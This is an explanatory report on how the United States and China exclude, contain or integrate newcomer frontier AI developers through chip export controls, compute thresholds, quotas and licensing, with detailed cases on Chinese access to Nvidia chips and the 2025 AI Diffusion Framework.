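# How great powers exclude, contain or integrate new frontier AI developers

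## Frontier developers, newcomers and the means of controlling them

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train general-purpose AI models with capabilities at or near the best of their time. In late 2026 the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. Other governments, including those of the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, want developers of their own. A newcomer is a state-backed developer of this kind that tries to join the frontier after others have reached it. It usually has to get chips, computing services or models from countries that already have them.

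A great power here is a state that can supply or deny others what they need to develop frontier AI, and can make third states follow its terms. It can exclude a newcomer by denying it access to these resources, contain it by allowing limited access to some of them, or integrate it by granting access in return for conditions such as security rules and investment. How much choice the great power has depends on which of the newcomer's needs a foreign government can refuse to meet.

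### What a frontier developer needs

The first means of control is compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, December 2023) put the number of chips required at tens of thousands and growing. The scale has since changed. Under an agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025, imports of advanced Nvidia chips were expected to reach 500,000 a year.

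Chips are also the input that a foreign government can most easily withhold, since customs officers can stop a server but can do little about an idea. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that compute is easier to control because it is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain, unlike algorithms and know-how.

The other inputs are harder to withhold. A data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity, which the host state provides itself. Some states do so more easily than the United States, where permitting rules and energy supply hold back construction, as CNAS points out. Capital is a barrier for most countries, since large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to the London institute Chatham House. It is much less of a barrier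 for a Gulf monarchy with a sovereign wealth fund. Washington can forbid its citizens to do certain work for foreign chipmakers, and its October 2022 controls covered some activities of "U.S. persons", but most skilled people in the field are free to move, publish and talk.

Existing models are also an input, because a developer can learn from a rival's product. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. CNAS reports that it is widely believed, though not an established finding, that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs) or through informal talk in Silicon Valley. Either route would be hard for a government to close. Even a company that refuses service to foreign customers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose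 trained parameters anyone can download and run.

CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, so after two years a newcomer would need about an eighth of what the first developer used. Denying newcomers chips can therefore delay them only for a limited time from matching capabilities that already exist. It is more effective at the frontier, where each advance has so far required much more compute than the last.

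### The chip supply chain

American firms have an 85% share of AI chip design, the first stage of production, and Chinese firms have 5%, according to MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Nvidia and AMD, both American, sell their chips on the open market, while Google and Amazon design their own. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer. Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The designers depend on software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and many use processor designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner.

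ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the other chipmaking equipment. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and its main competitor is Samsung of South Korea. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* explains in its account of the Stanford index that a new entrant would need decades of experience as well as the tools and the money. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but the technology and know-how remain with the Taiwanese company.

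A processor needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to become a usable AI chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy, and its key suppliers are the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats processor wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical components of the supply chain, and TSMC supplies the first two.

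The finished chips go into data centres, and most belong to a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. Even the leading developers rent much of what they use. OpenAI's compute comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A newcomer can also rent chips in someone else's data centre, without owning or importing them. A rule does not apply to this remote access if it covers only shipments to the newcomer's own country.

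### Who holds the computing power

No official census of AI chips exists. Epoch AI has made several estimates, which differ mainly in whether they track where new chips go, where large clusters (groups of chips that work as one machine) are located, or the nationality of the owner. The cluster estimate, which comes from its database, is the oldest of the three.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
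|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered from 2022 to 2026, by destination (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known clusters in May 2025, by location (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI for the US figure, Epoch AI for China's) | 71% (five firms alone) | just over 5% |

The American figure is stable across all three, but the Chinese figure varies, and there are good reasons to treat it with caution. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese firms had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or used remotely abroad, and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which measure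 chips by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100. That would be about 14% of the world total of roughly 20 million given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). ChinaTalk says it is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

Everyone else shares the remaining 18% or so, on the delivery estimate. The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its share of compute. Stanford's index lists 529 in Germany and 449 in China, yet Germany is marginal in Epoch's cluster data. Location is also an imperfect guide to who uses a system, since many are open to remote users, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes. The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% of new compute for 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first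 half of 2026.

On these numbers, the United States is clearly a great power in AI. It has the chip designers, the design software, the cloud companies and the leading models, and its law applies to chips that other countries make. China also qualifies, despite weak hardware. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but China can offer third countries capable low-cost models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", also cites China's many skilled engineers and its control over critical points in supply chains.

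Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are hard to classify. Each could halt the chip supply chain, which China could not do with its own chips. But none of them has used that position to set terms for how third states may build AI, so they hold chokepoints without being great powers in the sense used here. Chatham House thinks the field may yet become multipolar as defence spending and worries about dependence push more governments to build up their own industries, though it admits this is speculative. Its argument is stronger for the spread and application of AI than for the frontier, where the compute figures are evidence against it.

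### The newcomers of 2025 and 2026

The largest plans are in the Gulf. The Emirati project, led by the Abu Dhabi company G42, is a campus of data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia, whose state-owned developer is Humain, reached agreements in May 2025 involving over $80 billion of cross-border AI investment. Both figures come from announcements and do not measure chips in operation.

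Other newcomers started from engineering talent. In September 2025, Mistral AI of Paris raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML. The Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands that Grunewald and Phenicie had thought necessary sixteen months earlier. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025 by Stanford's count, against 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Britain, Israel and Ukraine have growing AI industries, especially in systems with both civil and military uses, and CNAS lists Brazil and India as emerging technology economies with strong AI ambitions.

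These countries lack very different things. The Gulf states have money and energy but must import nearly everything else. South Korea makes memory that Nvidia needs, which gives it something to bargain with. France and India have engineers, but far less compute than the American firms their developers would have to compete with.

Chinese developers belong on the list, but they are a special case. When the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, on October 7, 2022, they were entrants like any others. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and DeepSeek did not exist. But China was already a rival of the United States, and Washington gave that rivalry as its reason for the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's military modernisation, its surveillance and its aim of surpassing American and allied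 military capabilities, but not its developers' late arrival at the frontier. The Chinese case is by far the best documented example of exclusion, but it is weak evidence of how a great power treats newcomers in general, because these newcomers came from a rival state.

### How a US export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign destination, user or use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. A company that wants to ship a rack of advanced servers abroad has to work through several questions, and the answer to any of them can mean that it needs a licence.

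An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each type of good a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

Whether an advanced chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, which it publishes in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of its regulations. Group D:5 contains the more than twenty states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Britain, Japan, Germany, France, South Korea and India, whose developers can normally import advanced chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, a group for missile-technology concerns, and needs a licence. About 40 countries needed licences for these chips before November 2026, when BIS added five more, according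 to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule also requires licences for the Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The exporter must also check who the customer is. A company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 state, or with a parent there, needs a licence for these chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Frankfurt. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organisations, including Huawei since 2019, that need licences for specified goods wherever they are.

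Exports that require a licence can still be approved. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides each application under a stated policy, which strongly influences the outcome. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS presumed approval for most destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, and denial for those inside. A government can move from exclusion to something milder by changing the presumption, without changing the list of controlled goods.

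TSMC makes advanced chips in Taiwan, but the United States can still control them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. A chip can therefore fall under American law even if it contains no American parts. Because TSMC uses American tools, the rule can cover its advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises. The rule does not cover chips made without American technology, which is one reason China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry.

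### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips fall under code 3A090, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The text of the code, as it appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

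MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their values are summed, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

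Nvidia rates the main data-centre version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros in the data, but the rule counts only dense ones.

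The main TPP threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without it, a buyer could build a large system from many small chips, each just under the main limit. TPP is a rough measure of usefulness because it doesn't account for how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, so two chips with equal scores can perform very differently in practice. BIS separately limits the bandwidth per square millimetre of high-bandwidth memory.

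## Exclusion, containment and integration: definitions and hard cases

Whether a great power is excluding, containing or integrating a newcomer depends on what the newcomer is allowed to obtain, whether it is allowed to reach the frontier, who controls the chips, data centres or models afterwards, and what the newcomer must give in return.

| | Exclusion | Containment | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
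| What may it obtain? | None of the means that matter at the frontier | Some, up to a limit on quantity or quality | Enough for frontier work |
| May it reach the frontier? | No | No, or not for long | Yes |
| Who keeps control? | The great power, which hands nothing over | Mostly the great power, through caps, licences and reports | Both sides, on agreed terms |
| What must it give? | Nothing it could offer would be enough, short of changing sides | A promise to stay within the limits and pass nothing on | Security rules, investment or political alignment |

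The second question decides most cases, because containment and integration can both involve licences, inspections and promises. When a great power allows sales without limits or special conditions, as the United States more or less does when its companies ship chips to Britain or Japan, that is ordinary trade and falls outside all three approaches.

A state can reach the frontier as a customer or as a developer. A customer is allowed to buy the use of frontier models or rent chips to run them, while a developer is allowed to obtain enough compute, for long enough, to train frontier models of its own. Full integration means admission as a developer, and a great power can welcome a country as a customer while containing it as a developer.

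American policy has drawn this line openly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a global rule on chip exports that the Trump administration never enforced. Under the framework, trusted companies could place part of their computing capacity abroad "while keeping frontier training at home", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

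### Aims and effects, states and firms

One rule can combine several approaches. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers three aims from the AI Diffusion Framework: to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and trusted partner countries, to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, and to cut China off from advanced chips and closed models. The framework excluded China, but it would have welcomed most other countries as customers while containing them as developers.

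A policy's effects can differ from its aims. The October 2022 controls were meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, and one of their main criteria was how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia lowered that speed and sold Chinese firms the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as the banned A100 and H100. *Diffusion Confusion*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, concludes that the controls failed to meet their goal.

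It makes sense to classify a policy by its aim and judge it by its effect. If policies were classified by effect, a leaky embargo would count as containment, and a newcomer that smuggled enough chips would count as integrated. Aims are hard to establish, and Rhodium Group had to infer them. The best evidence is usually in a rule's terms, such as its thresholds and the presumption under which officials review licence applications.

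A government may also treat a country differently from the companies in it. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule exempts recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States. Exporters can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but they need one to supply a Malaysian company. The presence of frontier chips in Malaysia is thus weak evidence that Malaysian developers have access to them.

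### Five hard cases

**Most countries' chip quotas would have been large enough for one frontier training run.** The 2025 framework would have let each of these countries import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, equates that to 49,901 H100s, about twice the number of older and slower chips that trained GPT-4. CSIS reads the rule as an attempt to keep these countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10²⁶ operations per training run. But a country that put its whole quota into one cluster and ran it at 40% of the chips' rated speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

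This is still containment, because the quota was fixed while a frontier developer has to keep training larger models. CSIS calculates that the same allowance would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to further license applications, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

The classification is open to dispute because governments and companies could seek more chips than the quota allowed. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that a government could double its allowance by making certain commitments to Washington. Individual companies that met the security requirements could apply for the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips, over six times the national quota. For an approved company, the policy would have been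 much closer to integration.

When a foreign cloud company operates chips on a newcomer's soil, the arrangement may be containment or integration, and ownership of the building does very little to settle which. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) points out that one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the servers, run the digital security and use the computing power. If an American company does everything except own the building, the host country is a landlord and perhaps a customer, and the arrangement contains it as a developer. The arrangement becomes integration when a local developer has a firm right to use enough of the machines to train a frontier model.

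The objection to this answer is that the host state, unlike the cloud company, has police and soldiers. In its December 2024 essay on American AI exports, the Carnegie Endowment warns that physical access would make it easier for a host to steal model weights. It also warns that a government expecting a major breakthrough might seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A seized data centre would still need spare parts, software and eventually new chips from abroad, so the host would probably gain a training run or two and then fall behind.

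**Sale of second-best chips to a rival.** This is containment if the seller sets the limit to keep the rival below the frontier. The limit is hard to choose. Chinese engineers could partly work around the H800's disadvantage relative to the H100, and a buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this uses more electricity and networking. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek assembled a large enough cluster to train its V3 and R1 models, though DeepSeek admits that limited access to chips held it back. American critics can say such sales help a rival, while a Chinese developer can call them exclusion because the chips it most wants remain unavailable.

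Limits on rented chips are also hard to classify. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training. BIS reviews applications above that threshold case by case, according to Legal 500. The rule as written is containment, but if BIS refuses nearly every application, it will amount to exclusion from the frontier.

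**A great power may accept a state as a customer for its models but not as a developer.** It is then containing that state as a developer, however good the models it sells there. Sellers tend to see this as integration. BIS (2026), announcing the November rule, described the United States as committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

The sellers have a serious argument. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have changed the balance of power slowly, as they spread across whole economies. If AI follows this pattern, a country that uses foreign models well may gain more than one that trains a mediocre model at great expense. But a customer depends on the supplier's continuing consent. Status also matters. CSIS contrasts telling a country that it was never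 going to win with telling it that "you are not allowed to try", and few governments would accept the second message as partnership.

A company can cut off a customer's access to a model or rented chips in minutes. Chips that a newcomer has bought will keep running, but their use may still be restricted. If a foreign data centre starts to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the November 2026 threshold, chips already installed there can need a new authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

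Revocable access counts as integration for as long as it allows frontier training, but it leaves the supplier with most of the control. This classification is disputable because developers plan years ahead. A developer that expects to lose access to chips may hoard them, look for a second supplier or give up on large models, in which case the threat of withdrawal alone has contained it. Owning chips offers only partial protection, because the supplier can decline to sell the next generation and the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CSIS uses.

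### Control, diffusion and leverage

In an essay based on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, the Carnegie Endowment found three strategies among the people likely to shape American policy. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced AI within a small club of allies. It would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and probably allies important to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would stay outside. Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell as widely and quickly as possible, before Chinese competitors arrive. Supporters of leverage want to trade access for technological or political concessions.

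Control is exclusion applied to friendly countries as well as rivals. Diffusion is closest to ordinary trade, because the sellers want little from their customers except payment. Leverage can lead to either containment or integration, depending on how much the newcomer offers and how much the great power releases. This is why descriptions of the 2025 framework differ so much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as an attempt to formalize leverage as policy. That description fits the experience of a government willing to bargain, but a government with nothing to offer would have seen only the quota.

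AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) ties a great power's willingness to share AI to what it thinks winning the AI race would mean. A state that expects a military victory will share its models and chips only with a trusted circle. One that wants economic victory will try to sell to everybody. A mixed strategy is to grant access in exchange for allegiance and use exports to build a sphere of influence.

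The essay is mainly about middle powers, meaning advanced economies that do not lead in AI. If the great powers treat AI as a weapon, a middle power has to choose a patron and make itself both indispensable and trustworthy. If they treat AI as a commodity, a middle power needs only a source of income and can deal with both sides. Neutrality is therefore realistic mostly in the commercial case. The hardest case is when the United States guards its best systems while China sells cheaper ones freely. A middle power would then have to decide whether being near the frontier justifies aligning with Washington, without knowing how much the frontier will matter.

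This adds to Carnegie's typology, which covers only American choices, even though a newcomer's position depends on the policies of both great powers. The two powers did not have the same options in July 2025 because, according to the AI Frontiers essay, China was too far behind in compute and models to run a restrictive export regime of its own.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for exclusion is that even a short delay to a rival could be decisive if AI advances quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 memo the Carnegie Endowment discusses, expects breakthroughs within a few years that could transform weapons, cyber operations and economic growth. American officials have given more specific reasons. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites the danger that advanced models will help people build weapons of mass destruction,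 carry out powerful cyber attacks or conduct mass surveillance.

The argument for excluding even friendly newcomers is that each additional competitor makes a race harder to slow down. With three or four contenders at the frontier, each would have less time to test its models properly before release.

Some of the support for exclusion comes from interested parties. Anthropic argued in a 2025 submission on the framework that American dominance depends on a continued advantage in compute, and it asked for action against smuggling. Rhodium Group observes that developers of closed models have a business interest in limiting foreign challengers. Their argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for support from people who would gain nothing from exclusion.

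Opponents reply that delay is useful only if the great power uses it. If AI takes decades to spread through economies and armies, a lead of a year or two will matter little, and the excluded state will have used the time to build its own industry. The Carnegie Endowment mentions two precedents that supporters of diffusion often cite. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and its manufacturers mainly lost foreign customers as a result. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. The comparison is imperfect because neither technology depended on a supply chain as narrow as that for AI chips, but it does show that an exclusion policy needs an account of what happens when the delay ends.

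Containment lets a great power earn much of the revenue from exports while keeping the most sensitive work at home. It also makes smuggling harder. Officials cannot watch every data centre, but fewer chips can reach a rival if fewer spare ones are in circulation, which is how CSIS explains the 2025 quotas. Defenders of those quotas could add that the limits would have disrupted very little, since the United States and its 18 closest partners already had more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

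The main objection is political. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) considered the rule very unlikely to work and thought it might even have the opposite of its intended effect. CSIS describes how it could backfire. Ambitious states would resent being kept a generation behind, and some might band together to build a modest but independent set of AI technologies. Others would turn to open-weight models, where Chinese developers are the most prolific. The country quotas could also cause offence, because they would have publicly shown how far Washington trusts each government. One of Carnegie's industry sources called them a "trustometer".

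These were predictions, and the Trump administration abandoned the framework before anyone could test them. They also depend on offended governments having an alternative to American technology. Rhodium Group thinks that most would lose too much by waiting until they have built their own industry, and that even the most ambitious national AI plans will rely on Nvidia and the large American cloud companies.

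Integration is attractive to a great power that sells something scarce and expects the scarcity to end. While China cannot supply enough advanced chips, the United States can demand a lot in return for its own. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would limit those demands to AI security: a newcomer would have to protect model weights, report incidents and check who uses its data centres. Others would ask for military bases, votes at the United Nations or a break with Huawei. The Emirati company G42 reportedly gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment during negotiations over its partnership with Microsoft. Early customers may also stay, because changing cloud providers is expensive.

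But the great power can misjudge its bargaining position. It may give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or demand so much that the customer turns to China. Long negotiations can also delay exports, and Microsoft complained repeatedly about how slowly its licences for the Emirates arrived.

A newcomer that breaks its promises after delivery is a harder problem. If the great power supplied chips, it keeps some influence, because chips age and the newcomer will want replacements. It has much less influence if it shared model weights or technical knowledge, which it cannot take back once someone has copied them.

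## Exclusion: denying chips to Chinese developers

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep Chinese developers from getting the chips that frontier AI requires. It began with exclusion and moved towards containment in 2025 and 2026, when it allowed sales of second-best chips. By then the Chinese government was turning many of those chips away, so the number that reached Chinese developers depended on both governments.

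### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued two rules that restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A ban on chips alone would have left Chinese factories free to buy the equipment and make their own chips. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the controls and the release of ChatGPT as two shocks to Chinese developers that autumn.

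Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the 2022 limits and sold them in China for about a year. On October 17, 2023, BIS restricted these chips too. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced the limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on computing power per unit of chip area. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, since Chinese buyers could otherwise order chips through another country.

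The equipment controls depended on Japan and the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron and ASML could have supplied much of what American firms no longer sold. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some of the company's older deep ultraviolet machines. BIS then tightened its own rules on equipment for chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match the two allies, according to Mondaq. Epoch AI expects these controls to keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from exceeding the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade.

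BIS also targeted individual companies. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese organisations, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List for their work on chips and AI, and restricted chip factories anywhere in the world from supplying them. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, one of China's main developers of language models. Chinese developers already needed a licence for advanced chips, so a listing mostly cuts them off from other American goods and technology.

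In May 2025 BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The warning applied outside China as well, which made the chips less attractive to foreign buyers.

### Sales of the H20 and H200

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. It calculates only about 15% as fast as an H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference (running a trained model to answer users). According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

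Washington relented in July. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to rare earths, minerals and magnets that China had stopped supplying to American industry. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. But Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. About 700,000 H20s Nvidia had promised to Chinese customers sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

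On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. On January 15, 2026, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the supply available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which incurred a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that exporters had to disclose certain remote users of their customers' chips.

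Few of the H200 chips reached Chinese buyers. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

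On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. It had recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 25. Spread over the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, that comes to $4,000 each, about a tenth of what an H200 in a server had sold for in China a year earlier. Nvidia must therefore have recorded the sale of most of the stockpile in other quarters, or not recorded it yet.

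Chinese companies themselves still want American chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

### The argument for exclusion

The argument for denying China chips has four premises. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute. The United States and its allies can keep the necessary chips out of China. Chinese substitutes are too weak or too few to make up the loss. And the delay is worth more than the lost sales and the extra effort China puts into its own chip industry. All four must hold, since even perfect customs enforcement would be pointless if Huawei could supply every Chinese developer. Each is a matter of degree, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

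### How much compute the frontier needs

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. It cites experts who think a leading model could require millions of chips by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4. If so, a country with few chips will fall further behind each year.

Some recent Chinese models needed much less compute than this suggests. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, use a standard approximation:

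training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat 2.0, made by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only about 48 billion of them to process each token, a small piece of text. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ mark for a frontier run. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is considered frontier-class by some Western commentators and probably took a little over twice as many operations as LongCat. Moonshot has not disclosed its training data, so this estimate assumes that Kimi K3 was trained on the same number of tokens as LongCat.

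However, the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. The developer also needs compute to test designs and data, train smaller versions, refine the result and then serve customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicts that Chinese models will match American ones within the year, but says the United States still has a major advantage in total computing capacity. On this view, the premise is true of a frontier industry, even if a much smaller cluster can produce a single good model.

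Chinese executives disagree publicly about how much the chip shortage hurts. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said there was "no need to worry" because Huawei could connect many weaker chips into a competitive system, TechCentral reports. Both men have a commercial interest in their claims, since Tencent wants to buy American chips and Huawei wants to sell Chinese ones.

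Prices are harder evidence. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Compute is clearly scarce there, although Beijing's refusal to let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong must explain some of the increase.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, but only about 3% of the world's.

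Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated sales on the Chinese grey market by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the inputs are weak. Drawing on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

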